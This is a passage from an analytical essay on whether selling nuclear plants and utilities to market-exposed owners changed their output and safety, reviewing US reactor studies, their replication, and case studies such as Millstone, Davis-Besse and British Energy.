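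A public owner can also run short of money. ORR reported in July 2026 that financial pressure had affected Network Rail's renewals, and told the company to show that it had assessed the risk whenever it postponed work.

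## Comparing sold plants with unsold ones: US nuclear power

In Britain, the track's ownership and funding changed at the same time across the whole network. US nuclear power allows a better comparison because utilities transferred 48 reactors to independent power producers and kept the other 55, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated safety at all of them.

### How states chose the reactors

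State governments largely decided whether reactors were sold, so the selection was not random, as it would be in an ideal experiment. But they were making decisions about the whole electricity industry, including coal and gas plants. Davis and Wolfram point out that in every state except Michigan, utilities sold either all of their reactors or none. That makes it unlikely that anyone chose individual reactors because they were about to improve.

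The two groups were similar in size and age. At the end of 1998, the reactors that utilities later sold were about 19 years old on average, and the others were about 18. The groups differed much more in location. Half of the sold reactors were in the Northeast, where there were no unsold ones, and two-thirds of the unsold reactors were in the South. Boiling water reactors, which make steam inside the reactor vessel, made up 46 percent of the sold group and 22 percent of the unsold group.

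Benson studied what predicted the sale of 126 American reactors. Utilities were more likely to sell a reactor if it was in a state with liberal policies or had taken a long time to build. Slow construction was expensive and raised electricity prices, and high prices were one of the main reasons states restructured. Once he allowed for these factors, a reactor's reliability before 1996 was practically unrelated to whether its owner sold it. This is reassuring for comparisons between sold and unsold reactors, although the sold ones had run somewhat less than the others in the 1980s and 1990s.

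The unsold reactors were not all under pure cost-of-service regulation either, since some belonged to government-owned utilities and others had regulators who rewarded good performance. From 1988, for instance, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant received a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour the plant produced, and output rose substantially. Managers of unsold reactors could also copy methods that worked at sold ones. Performance rewards and copying would both make the comparison understate the effect of market prices.

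### The equation

Davis and Wolfram estimate the effect of a sale with this equation:

*Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Dᵢₜ + β₂Xᵢₜ + δᵢ + ωₜ + εᵢₜ*

*Yᵢₜ* is the electricity that reactor *i* produced in month *t*, as a percentage of what it would have produced by running nonstop at its original design capacity. *Dᵢₜ* is 0 until the reactor's sale and 1 afterwards. *Xᵢₜ* stands for the reactor's age. *δᵢ* is a constant for each reactor that accounts for its design, location and anything else about it that never changes. *ωₜ* is a constant for each month that accounts for anything that affected all reactors at once. *εᵢₜ* is the unexplained remainder, and *β₁* is the effect of the sale in percentage points.

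Some invented figures for two reactors show what these terms do.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold reactor | 79 | 92 | +13 |
| Unsold reactor | 85 | 88 | +3 |
| Difference | −6 | +4 | +10 |

The estimate of *β₁* is 10 points. The sold reactor improved by 13 points, but the unsold one improved by 3 over the same period, and *ωₜ* removes that shared change. Comparing the two reactors only after the sale would give an effect of 4 points, because the sold reactor started 6 points behind. *δᵢ* removes that initial difference.

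The real data show a similar pattern. Davis and Wolfram estimate a gain of 6.5 points without the reactor terms and 10.4 points with them. The second estimate is higher because the sold reactors had performed worse than the unsold ones before the sales.

### More electricity from the same reactors

Their main data are monthly and run from 1970 to 2009, with more than 36,000 observations. The published paper of 2012 reports a 10 percent increase in operating performance, worth $2.5 billion a year at average wholesale prices. Because the extra electricity replaced power from coal and gas, it also avoided about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. (The increase is more exactly about 10 percentage points, as NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011) puts it. Unsold reactors averaged 87 percent of design capacity in 2000, so 10 points is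 nearly 12 percent.)

The 2011 version of the paper tests the result in many ways, of which these are the most useful.

| Test | Gain in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Without reactors in the Northeast | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Without the years 1996–1998 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Without the ten reactors that closed for a year or more in 1996–1998 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| With separate terms for those closures and the three years after each | 7.4 | 1.5 |
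| Allowing for the number of other reactors the operator runs | 7.8 | 2.3 |

The estimate without the Northeast addresses much of the concern about geography. The long closures of the late 1990s are a bigger problem. Utilities later sold seven of the ten reactors involved, including two at Millstone in Connecticut. A reactor that has just been shut for two years will almost certainly run more in the next two, whoever owns it. Davis and Wolfram keep the closures in their main estimate because they count avoiding such closures as part of what a sale achieves. That is a fair argument about the future, but counting the closures attributes to the sales a recovery that was probably coming anyway. The estimates of 7 to 9 points are still large and seem safer.

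The sales also left fewer companies running the reactors. In the mid-1990s, the operator of a typical reactor ran fewer than three others, and by 2009 it ran more than six others. A company with many reactors can keep its own specialist refuelling crews and apply lessons from one plant at the rest, so some of the gain might have come from company size rather than market prices.

Davis and Wolfram can separate these effects because some reactors joined larger fleets without being sold to independent producers. Some operators merged, as when several Ohio and Pennsylvania companies formed FirstEnergy in 1997. Entergy, a southern utility, bought reactors in the Northeast while it continued to run five regulated ones in the South, so those five became part of a larger fleet. Each additional reactor in an operator's fleet was associated with a gain of 0.48 points, with a standard error of 0.28.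 Accounting for fleet size reduced the estimated effect of a sale from 10.2 points to 7.8. Fleet size therefore seems to explain about a quarter of the gain, and the rest came from market exposure or something else that accompanied it, such as new managers at the minority of reactors that went to outside buyers.

Davis and Wolfram used daily reports that operators sent the NRC from 1999 to 2009 to see how the sold reactors produced more. These reactors ran about 14 more days a year, but not at noticeably higher power on the days they ran. The average shutdown became about 6 days shorter, from a norm of 21, while the number of shutdowns hardly changed. Neither figure is statistically significant on its own, but the monthly data are also consistent with shorter shutdowns, since the largest gains came in May and November, when operators traditionally refuel.

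Quicker refuelling may mean better planning or less thorough maintenance, and output figures don't show which. The staffing figures give some cause for concern. At six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow to 2002, average employment fell by 18 percent, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 utility plants. Six plants are too few for a firm conclusion, and regulated utilities may have employed more people than they needed. But the new owners evidently cut costs, as opponents of the sales had expected.

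### What a day of shutdown costs

At a wholesale price of $60 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1.3 million in profit for each day it is idle, so running 14 extra days a year adds almost $18 million in profit. Hausman argues that owners maintain their plants better to avoid this loss.

A small model shows when the argument works. Suppose an owner spends *m* on maintenance, and the expected number of idle hours, *h(m)*, falls as *m* rises, but by less with each extra dollar. Each idle hour reduces profit by *π*. Under cost-of-service regulation, customers bear part of both costs, so the owner bears a share *k* of maintenance spending and a share *s* of the profit lost to idle hours. The owner minimizes *km + sπh(m)* by spending until *−πh′(m) = k/s*, where the left side is the lost profit that one more dollar of maintenance would prevent.

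An independent power producer bears all of its maintenance costs and losses, so *k* and *s* both equal 1, and it spends on maintenance until the last dollar saves one dollar of output. A regulated utility's spending depends on the ratio of the two shares. If it bears 20 percent of maintenance costs but only 5 percent of the losses, it stops when another dollar would still save four dollars of output, so a sale leads to more maintenance. If it bears 5 percent of the costs and 20 percent of the losses, it keeps spending until the last dollar saves only 25 cents of output, so a sale leads to less maintenance.

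Theory alone therefore cannot predict whether maintenance will rise or fall, even for faults that stop production. Davis and Wolfram's results suggest that utilities had been closer to the first case, since the reactors ran more after they were sold. The argument also covers only dangers that show up in *h(m)*, so it leaves out faults that do not interrupt production, such as a defective backup pump.

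### Hausman's measures of safety

Hausman applied the same kind of comparison to safety, controlling for nationwide trends and for differences between plants in technology and size. All four outcomes she examined improved at sold plants relative to unsold ones.

| Outcome | What it records | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction | How many hours the reactor runs |
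| Fires | Fires at the plant | Chance, because fires are rare |
| Escalated enforcement | The more serious actions that the NRC takes over violations | How closely inspectors look |
| Radiation exposure | The dose that workers receive | How long shutdowns last |

She says the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are fairly rare, but that they held up when she changed the specification. The outcomes also come from different sources, which helps because a plant manager who wanted a better record might be slow to report a small fire, but could not easily hide a sudden loss of power from the grid or decide what the NRC would penalize.

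The last two rows of the table are less convincing than the first two. Workers receive most of their radiation during refuelling and maintenance, when they enter parts of the plant that are closed while the reactor runs. Shorter shutdowns would reduce their exposure even if nothing else about the plant became safer. That benefits the workers, but it is weak evidence about the danger to people living nearby. The NRC's enforcement campaign of the late 1990s had fallen heavily on reactors that utilities were about to sell. Enforcement would probably have fallen somewhat from that peak under any owner, and the decline would look like an effect of the sale.

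Initiating events are the most informative of the four, partly because the sales should have made them more common. A reactor that is already shut cannot have an emergency shutdown, so more running time means more chances for one. If sold reactors ran 4 percent more days, as the daily data imply, they would have had 4 percent more events at an unchanged risk per day. If running time rose as much as output did, the increase in events would have been nearer 12 percent. Hausman found fewer events despite the extra running time, so the risk per day of running must have fallen by somewhat more than the yearly count did. The yearly count matters to people near a reactor, but the daily risk is a better measure of how well the new owners ran their plants.

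As a partial check on safety, Davis and Wolfram counted automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, in which a safety system drives the control rods into the reactor and stops the chain reaction within seconds. There were 831 from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. Reactors had about 30 percent fewer after they were sold. The drop is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), but the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 5 percent.

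This evidence against any deterioration looks strong, but it has two weaknesses. The daily data begin only in 1999, so they cover at most a few years before each of the early sales, and only months before the first. And when Davis and Wolfram plotted the yearly scram rates of the two groups, both fell steadily with little sign of a growing gap, which is some reason to doubt an effect as large as 30 percent.

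### The replication

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the evidence on initiating events and corrected several problems with the data and methods in earlier research, including Hausman's. The estimated effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer significant under any of their specifications.

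The date at which a reactor counts as deregulated is a likely source of error in all such studies. Lei, Tsai and Kleit (2017) had already argued in *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity* that the date of sale is an imperfect marker. They prefer the date on which a reactor left its utility's rate base, the list of assets on which a regulator allows the utility to earn a return. A reactor's finances could change before or after the formal transfer. But wrong dates usually make an effect look smaller. When Davis and Wolfram gave every sold reactor the same date, January 2001, their estimated gain in output fell from 10.2 points to 7.9. Wrong dates are therefore unlikely to explain an overestimated effect on safety.

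The result's dependence on 2008 and 2009 is more damaging. Leaving out two years should make the estimate only slightly less certain. The average rate implies that each group had roughly 250 emergency shutdowns before the sales and 250 in the seven years after. With those numbers, and if shutdowns are independent, removing two of the seven years widens the margin of error by only about 10 percent. So either the original result was only just significant, or those two years were unusual.

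The sold reactors might have improved slowly as their new owners learned, with the benefit visible only towards the end. Davis and Wolfram found a similar pattern in output, where the sold reactors' lead grew through the 2000s. But a lasting improvement should still show up after two years are removed from the data, provided there are enough later years, while a difference caused by a run of good luck at sold reactors or bad luck at unsold ones would disappear.

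Hausman replied to Lei and Tsai in a two-page *Comment* (2019) in the same issue of *Energy Economics*. Specialists can reasonably disagree about how to code an event or date a sale. But whoever is right about the individual corrections, a general conclusion about ownership and safety is harder to defend if its significance depends on two particular years.

Lei and Tsai's result also does not prove that the sales had no effect. With 250 events in each group both before and after the sales, the number at sold reactors would have to fall by about 22 percent relative to the others for the change to be statistically significant. A true improvement or deterioration of 10 or 15 percent would usually go undetected.

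The finding about output has held up much better. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated Davis and Wolfram's analysis with more years of data, allowed for environmental rules that took effect at about the same time, and still found a gain in output from a sale.

The sales almost certainly made reactors run more. They probably did not cause a large increase in malfunctions, since every published estimate of their effect points to either fewer malfunctions or no clear change, even though the reactors ran longer. Hausman's claim that safety improved may be right, but the evidence for it is now too fragile to rely on. Even the weaker conclusion, that malfunctions probably did not rise much, counts strongly against the prediction that owners who depended on market prices would quickly let their reactors decay.

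### Running reactors at higher power

Owners can also get more electricity from a reactor by raising its maximum permitted power, which the industry calls an uprate. Lei and colleagues studied uprate applications for investor-owned reactors between 1991 and 2012. Owners of deregulated reactors were more than twice as likely to invest in an uprate as owners of regulated ones.

The smallest uprates add less than 2 percent and mostly depend on measuring water flow more accurately. The largest add up to 20 percent and require major changes to equipment. Uprates can be very profitable. Entergy spent roughly $300 million to add 460 megawatts at its plants in New York and New England, and at typical prices it would have earned that back in about eighteen months.

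Part of the extra power comes from reducing safety margins that the original designers built in and engineers now consider larger than necessary. This change might not show up in counts of malfunctions, because a reactor with a thinner margin may run well for decades but leave less time to respond in a severe accident. However, the NRC has to approve every uprate, the owner has to submit a new safety analysis, and the work often includes replacing old equipment.

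Owners of deregulated reactors do not seem to have been reckless in raising their reactors' power. Those with boiling water reactors tended to choose the largest uprates, while those with pressurized water reactors, where large uprates are riskier and more expensive, tended to choose smaller ones. The worst failure that Lei and colleagues describe happened at San Onofre in California, which was never sold. Its utility replaced the steam generators in 2010 and 2011, partly to prepare for a power increase, then found faults in the new ones and eventually closed the plant permanently.

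### Reliability in other countries

If exposure to market prices makes reactors run better, it should do so outside the United States too. Benson extended Davis and Wolfram's analysis to 552 reactors worldwide, with data from 1970 to 2017. He measured availability, the share of a reactor's maximum output that it produced or could have produced if the grid had needed it. This measure suits countries such as France, where nuclear power supplies so much of the electricity that operators sometimes have to reduce reactors' output.

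He recorded whether each reactor was privately or government owned, whether a wholesale market existed, and whether the business running the reactor was separate from the one running the power lines. The table shows how much higher reactor availability was with both a wholesale market and separation than with neither. The figures for private reactors are differences between two of his estimates.

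| Countries | Government-owned reactors | Private reactors |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.6 points | +5.5 points |
| Britain, Spain, Sweden and Finland | +4.2 points | +5.4 points |
| United States and Canada | +11.4 points | +7.4 points |

Benson concludes that restructuring brought large gains in the United States and Canada and modest gains or none elsewhere. The contrast is striking for government-owned reactors, where only the North American figure is statistically significant. It is much less clear for private reactors, because the European gain is not far below the North American one and both have wide margins of error.

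Government-owned reactors in North America, such as Ontario's, appear to have gained at least as much from restructuring as private ones did, which suggests that market exposure can change how a public company behaves. Reactors can also perform well without private owners. Between 2009 and 2018, China's state-owned reactors lost 0.9 percent of their potential output to unplanned problems, compared with 1.9 percent in the United States and 13.3 percent in Britain.

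Worldwide, availability was about 6 points lower at government-owned reactors with half-finished reforms, which had been split from the power-line business without gaining a market to sell into, than at those that had not been reorganized at all. Part of the reason may be that separation alone gave managers a new organization to run but no new reward for running it well.

Benson calls these results preliminary. Because states and countries chose whether to restructure, he also estimated the effects using outside causes of reform, such as European Union directives that obliged members to act. Those estimates suggested smaller effects, possibly zero, although he was not yet confident that he had programmed them correctly. Some of his categories also contain very few reactors. For example, the North American figure for private ownership alone rests on 11 reactors at three plants.

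Reliability also differs from safety. Unplanned losses of output are related to initiating events, because a broken pump can cause both. But planned shutdowns also lower availability, and some are done to make a plant safer. Benson's work supports the first half of Hausman's argument, that owners respond to the cost of shutdowns, but does not test the second half.

### Where the American result might not hold

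Hausman cautions that the most important risk, a catastrophic release of radiation, cannot be measured directly, so she has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. The absence of a disaster at the 48 sold reactors is almost no evidence of their safety, because by the rule of three their record to the end of 2009 is compatible with as many as one disaster every two or three years across the group.

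The financial incentive is also weakest for this kind of accident, because limits on liability mean that an owner would not pay for all the damage. In the model, the owner loses *π* for each hour the plant is idle, so it has good reason to prevent a fault that closes the plant for a week. It has much less reason to spend money on reducing a danger that might kill thousands of people once in ten thousand years. Hausman concludes that strict rules on safety and maintenance are always necessary.

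Her explanation for the good record also relies on the regulator's power to close an unsafe plant. The NRC regulated every reactor in the American studies, so these studies cannot show what would happen if that power weakened.

Some separate evidence suggests that scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares American reactors by how long the regulator took to review their operating licence applications. Reactors with longer reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other factors. The longer reviews may have caught more faults before the reactors started, but the owners who received them may already have been more thorough, so the finding is only suggestive.

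Hausman's last doubt concerns plants that are about to close. Maintenance is an investment, and the owner needs time to earn it back. If a $10 million repair prevents two idle days a year, worth about $2.5 million in total, it pays for itself in four years. An owner who expects to run the reactor for another twenty years should make the repair, but one who expects to close it in two would lose about $5 million by doing so. The repair can also lose money if electricity prices fall so far that an idle day no longer costs much. When an owner has little left to lose from a shutdown, the regulator has to require the repair. Most of the American data come from years when nuclear plants earned very large operating profits.

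## Looking behind the average: nuclear operators under cost pressure

The American studies measure how the average reactor changed after it was sold. But a disaster would probably happen at one of the worst plants, and those can become more dangerous even while the average improves.

Suppose 100 reactors each have three safety-system failures a year. A few years later, 95 of them have two a year and the other five have eight, so the average has fallen by 23 percent, from 3 to 2.3. If a serious accident happens only when three independent backup systems fail at once, its probability is proportional to the cube of the failure rate. On an arbitrary scale, the total risk has risen by 23 percent, from 100 × 3³ = 2,700 to 95 × 2³ + 5 × 8³ = 3,320, and the five reactors with eight failures account for more than three-quarters of the new total.

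Those figures are invented, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found a similar split among real plants. *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) reports that the NRC's safety indicators had improved across the industry since 1989, while several plants did badly year after year. The NRC kept a Watch List of plants that needed extra attention, and 41 of the country's 110 reactors had been on it at some point in 11 years. GAO examined three plants closely.

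| Plant | Owner | Safety-system failures per year, 1989–96 | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | | About 3 | |
| Millstone 2, Connecticut | Northeast Utilities (private) | About 7 | From February 1996 |
| Cooper, Nebraska | Nebraska Public Power District (public) | About 6 | Nine months in 1994–95 |
| Salem 1 and 2, New Jersey | Public Service Electric and Gas (private) | About 5 per reactor | From mid-1995 |

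### Four warning signs

An outsider looking for such plants can check for budget cuts, maintenance backlogs, staff complaints and downgrades by the regulator. A repair backlog is a more direct sign of danger than a budget cut, which may only reflect efficiency. The NRC tried an indicator of unresolved maintenance in 1986 but dropped it after the industry objected.

Complaints and fault reports can mislead in the same way as Network Rail's injury figures. An NRC official once compared a reactor on the Watch List with one that had spent almost four years on the agency's list of good performers, and found similar indicators at both. The official concluded that managers at the good plant were reporting more than managers elsewhere.

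Downgrades tend to come late. According to GAO, the NRC knew that about half of the plants on the Watch List were poor performers long before it listed them. It never listed the Cooper plant.

### Millstone

All four signs appeared at Millstone, where Northeast Utilities ran three reactors. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (MacAvoy and Rosenthal, 2001) describes how the company adopted a low-cost strategy in the mid-1980s and kept to it for a decade, despite strong resistance from employees, regulators and the public. An independent auditor found that managers put off maintenance and let the repair backlog grow because they wanted to trim costs before competition arrived.

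| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | Senior NRC managers note that all three reactors have been getting worse for two years |
| 1992 | The company starts an improvement programme, but the safety indicators of Millstone 2 worsen |
| May–August 1993 | Workers try about 30 times to repair a leaking valve at Millstone 2 while the reactor runs |
| March 1995 | NRC officials take their concerns to the company's trustees |
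| January 1996 | The NRC puts all three reactors on the Watch List |
| February–March 1996 | Millstone 2 and 3 shut down; Millstone 1 is already idle |
| June 1996 | The NRC forbids any restart without a decision by its commissioners |

Workers kept trying to repair the valve for 74 days because the company wanted to avoid a shutdown. They eventually damaged it so badly that the reactor had to stop anyway. If the valve had failed completely, the reactor could have lost cooling water. The NRC fined the company $237,500, which was less than the $249,000 to $310,000 that a single day's shutdown cost a typical owner.

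An NRC inspector at the site had recommended closing the reactor during those weeks, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no legal basis for it. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its history, at Peach Bottom in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. It had much more power over a plant that had already stopped, because it could refuse permission to restart. At Salem, the NRC required the owner to fix 43 technical problems before restarting, and all but five of them had existed while the reactors were running.

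This weakens the argument that fear of the regulator keeps owners careful. In the 1990s, an owner had good reason to fear that its plant would stay closed for a long time once it had shut down, but much less reason to expect the NRC to force a shutdown.

Northeast's chief executive, Bernard Fox, told state lawmakers that replacement electricity during the closure would cost up to $30 million a month and that shareholders would bear most of it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the company also spent more than $500 million just on checking that two of the reactors matched their approved designs and correcting the differences. It never reopened the third reactor. Northeast's power stations were then auctioned off, and Dominion, whose Virginia utility had lent managers for the recovery, bought Millstone in 2001.

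People disagree about how much spending cuts were to blame. Bruce Kenyon, whom Northeast hired to rescue the plant, denied that the cuts had caused the decline. He said Millstone's resources had been in line with the rest of the industry and blamed ineffective leaders and inefficient procedures. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997) blamed both cost cutting and an arrogant management style, and held the NRC partly responsible. In its own assessment, the company named too much emphasis on containing costs as one root cause of poor performance in 1990 and 1991.

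The evidence that cost cutting contributed seems stronger to me than Kenyon's denial, but his point about resources may still be right.

Northeast had once been one of the industry's leading operators, so it could have cut spending heavily and still spent as much as others. Anyone comparing Millstone's budget with those of other plants might have noticed nothing wrong, but inspectors on site could see the growing backlog.

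MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that the company ignored such a large risk because its managers benefited from the cost cutting, its shareholders bore most of the risk, and its board did not restrain the managers. A 1996 consultant's report also found that bonuses placed too much weight on cost and production and too little on safety. Unlike Railtrack's managers, who had not understood how dangerous their rails were, Northeast's had received warnings for five years. The threat of a ruinous shutdown makes a plant safer only if the people who set its budget expect a shutdown to hurt them.

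Northeast was a private utility under cost-of-service regulation throughout, but it was cutting costs because it expected competition. This adds to the problem that the long closures pose for comparing sold and unsold plants. Millstone's two surviving reactors count as sold only from 2001, so if the prospect of competition caused some of their decline, the comparison attributes that harm to the old system.

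### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

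An NRC task force concluded that the owner, the NRC and the industry could have prevented the damage. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, all three had failed to follow up on experience at other reactors, the owner had not paid enough attention to safety problems, and the NRC had not connected the information it already had. During refuelling in 2000, plant staff had shown an NRC inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid.

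The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, was a private company whose regulated utilities held the plant until December 2005, when they moved it to an unregulated affiliate. Ohio had opened its retail electricity market in January 2001 but froze prices until the end of 2005. Because its prices were frozen, the company could keep what it saved on maintenance but had to pay for replacement power during a shutdown. It therefore had much the same incentives as an independent power producer, although Davis and Wolfram's method treats the plant as unsold until the transfer.

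In late 2001 the NRC wanted reactors of this type to stop for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. After it shut down, the plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems behind the corrosion.

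Davis-Besse is a more troubling case than Millstone for anyone who relies on safety indicators. The NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer, and the corrosion did not interrupt production. The plant would have looked healthy by a count of emergency shutdowns, such as the one Hausman used.

### British Energy

When the British government sold British Energy in 1996, the company planned to cut more jobs. A minister told Parliament that the company had made clear the cuts would not compromise safety (Hansard, 1996). By January 2000, the company had cut just over 1,000 jobs (Hansard, 2000). Some of the cuts had begun in the run-up to the sale.

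The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the safety regulator, audited the company in 1999 because it suspected the cuts had gone too far. Inspectors interviewed more than 250 people. The American campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000) later sent the audit to the NRC to oppose the sale of an American reactor to a company that British Energy half owned.

The company had expected to do "less, with less", but in its English division the work did not shrink along with the staff. Contractors filled the gaps, including some former employees who had just taken severance pay. The remaining staff had to supervise the contractors as well as do their own work. Some worked long overtime that the company's records did not fully show.

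Inspectors were most concerned about the loss of expertise. The English division had never worked out the minimum set of skills it needed to keep, and it had only one person with knowledge of each of several specialized subjects. The Scottish division had only contractors in some technical areas. Both divisions were supposed to meet certain conditions before letting someone leave, but managers had weakened them. For example, a requirement to provide a trained replacement became a promise to provide training.

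The audit also found that staff at all levels were committed to safety and that some managers had successfully argued for smaller cuts. Inspectors found no sign that anyone was suppressing safety concerns. They judged that the problems were significant over the medium to long term but did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations.

The regulator told British Energy to stop cutting staff until it could show that it had predicted its workload reliably and that further cuts would not affect safety. It also withheld consent to merge the two divisions' technical teams. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* counts 103 recommendations. In August 1999 the regulator had added a condition to every nuclear site licence to control changes in organization and staffing. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when a draft of the audit leaked, the regulator explained,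 "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late."

The British regulator intervened much earlier than the NRC did at Millstone, acting on the loss of people and knowledge before equipment had visibly deteriorated. Because the regulator interrupted the cuts, the audit cannot show whether they would eventually have caused an accident.

British Energy's finances then collapsed. Wholesale electricity prices had fallen sharply, while many of the costs of running reactors and handling spent fuel stayed the same. In September 2002 the company asked the government for help. The government lent it £410 million and soon raised the limit to £650 million, citing nuclear safety and security of electricity supply. After a restructuring completed in 2005, the original shareholders held 2.5 percent of the company, and taxpayers had taken on much of the risk of its nuclear liabilities.

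The National Audit Office's *Risk Management* (2004) found that the responsible department recognized this risk to taxpayers but did little to keep evaluating it while the company appeared successful. When the company's situation worsened, the department monitored it more closely but believed it could not actively manage the risk. A government cannot let a nuclear operator run out of money, because somebody has to keep cooling the reactors and guarding the fuel. The sale had therefore left the state with the cost of the worst outcome. The NRC anticipated a similar problem in the United States and requires owners without regulated prices to pass additional financial tests and give further assurance that money will be available for decommissioning, according to its *Effects Of Electric Utility Market Deregulation* (2004).

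### Plants about to close

Hausman warned that owners have less reason to maintain a plant they expect to close. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, which Entergy bought in 1999, looks like an example. The NRC now sorts reactors into five columns, from routine inspection in column 1 to compulsory closure in column 5. In September 2015 it moved Pilgrim to column 4 after repeated unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures. Six weeks later Entergy announced that it would close the plant by June 2019.

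The order of events only partly fits the warning. Pilgrim's rating fell before Entergy announced the closure, and the NRC moved the plant back to column 1 in March 2019, less than three months before it closed. Entergy may have expected to close Pilgrim long before it said so, since low electricity prices were already hurting the plant. The plant later recovered under intensive inspection, which fits Hausman's case for strict rules.

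Other plants make Pilgrim harder to interpret. Entergy's Arkansas Nuclear One, which had regulated prices and no closure date, was also in column 4 in 2015. Vermont Yankee, which Entergy closed at the end of 2014, never fell that low. These few plants neither confirm nor refute Hausman's warning. A better test would compare the ratings of every closed plant during its last five years of operation with those of similar plants that stayed open.

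### Publicly owned reactors

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation with no shareholders. It sets its own electricity prices and faced almost no competition in the 1980s. In 1985 it shut down all five of its operating reactors because of safety problems. At its Sequoyah plant, it could not show that electrical equipment would work during an accident. Employees raised thousands of safety concerns, many about a plant that TVA was still building.

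The first of the five reactors did not restart until 1988, and the last stayed closed until 2007. In 1997, GAO found that two of TVA's reactors at Browns Ferry had been on the Watch List for ten years, compared with seven for the two at Dresden, a privately owned plant in Illinois.

TVA also had money troubles. By 1984 it had cancelled eight of its 17 planned reactors, after spending billions of dollars. Its debts may have contributed to the problems at its working reactors, but weak management is at least as plausible an explanation. Cooper's public owner also managed its plant badly. Some of the plant's faults dated from its first start-up in 1974, and an NRC audit described its managers as "living with problems, not fixing them".

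In Britain, state ownership did not prevent the kind of staff cuts at British Energy that worried inspectors. At Dounreay, a state-owned nuclear site in Scotland, a 1998 audit found that reorganization and heavy use of contractors had badly weakened the operator's technical expertise. Laurence Williams, the chief nuclear inspector, saw "no significant difference between the public and private sectors" in the pressure to cut staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

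### Cost pressure and ownership

| Case | Owner | Prices or funding | Pressure on costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone, to 1996 | Private | Cost-of-service regulation | Expected competition |
| Davis-Besse, to 2002 | Private | Frozen retail prices | Company kept savings and paid for shutdowns |
| British Energy, 1996–2002 | Private, formerly state | Wholesale market | Investors' expectations, then falling prices |
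| Pilgrim, 2015 | Private | Wholesale market | Low prices and approaching closure |
| Dounreay, 1998 | State | Government budget | Reorganization and outsourcing |
| TVA, 1985 | State | Set its own prices | Debts from cancelled reactors |

Private and public operators both faced cost pressure, which could arise without a sale. Northeast Utilities cut costs in anticipation of a market that did not yet exist. The TVA and Cooper cases suggest that a plant can also decline without competition or shareholders. Ownership alone therefore seems less useful for predicting where cuts will become dangerous than who keeps the savings, who pays if the plant closes, and whether anyone can stop the cuts in time.

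These cases cannot show how often cost pressure makes a plant unsafe, because they drew attention by going wrong. A private study cited by GAO estimated that competition could force as many as 37 American nuclear sites, about half of the total, to close because their costs were too high. Yet in June 1996 only the three Millstone reactors were in the NRC's category for plants it would not allow to run. If half of all sites were under cost pressure, we would expect about half of the troubled sites to be under it too, even if it did no harm.

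A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Millstone shows that the risk of an enormous loss does not always make a company careful, and Davis-Besse shows that a plant can run well while a serious danger grows. Accident counts and average output would not have revealed these dangers in time. But none of the reactors in the table had an accident that harmed the public in these years, so they are evidence that safety margins shrank, and they don't show how often this leads to disaster.

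A fairer test would choose plants by the size of their staff or budget cuts before looking at their safety. The audit of British Energy comes closest, because the cuts were a large part of the reason for the audit. However, inspectors had already noticed some poor technical work. The audit found weaknesses that needed correcting, but no immediate danger.

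## Testing the finding elsewhere: water, gas and electricity

A fault that shuts an American reactor costs its owner more than a million dollars a day, and the NRC can refuse to let the reactor restart. Owners of water, gas and electricity networks rarely face such losses. A company with a leaking gas main can keep selling gas to nearly all its customers. A sewer that spills into a river still drains the houses connected to it, and no regulator can shut off a city's water for a year while the owner improves how it runs the system. If the fear of losing revenue kept the sold reactors safe, private owners should do worse on safety in these industries.

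### Piped water and child deaths in Argentina

Yet some of the best evidence in favour of private operators comes from water. In the 1990s Argentina handed the water companies of about 30 percent of its municipalities to private operators, mostly under long concessions that left the pipes in public ownership. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky 2004, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2005) compared the change in child mortality in those municipalities with the change elsewhere.

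This is the difference-in-differences design that Hausman applied to reactor safety, but with far more events. The data cover 165,542 child deaths between 1990 and 1999, according to IDP's *Could privatizing the sanitation sector help combat infant mortality?*. Child mortality fell 8 percent in the areas that privatized their water, relative to the others, and 26 percent in the poorest of those areas.

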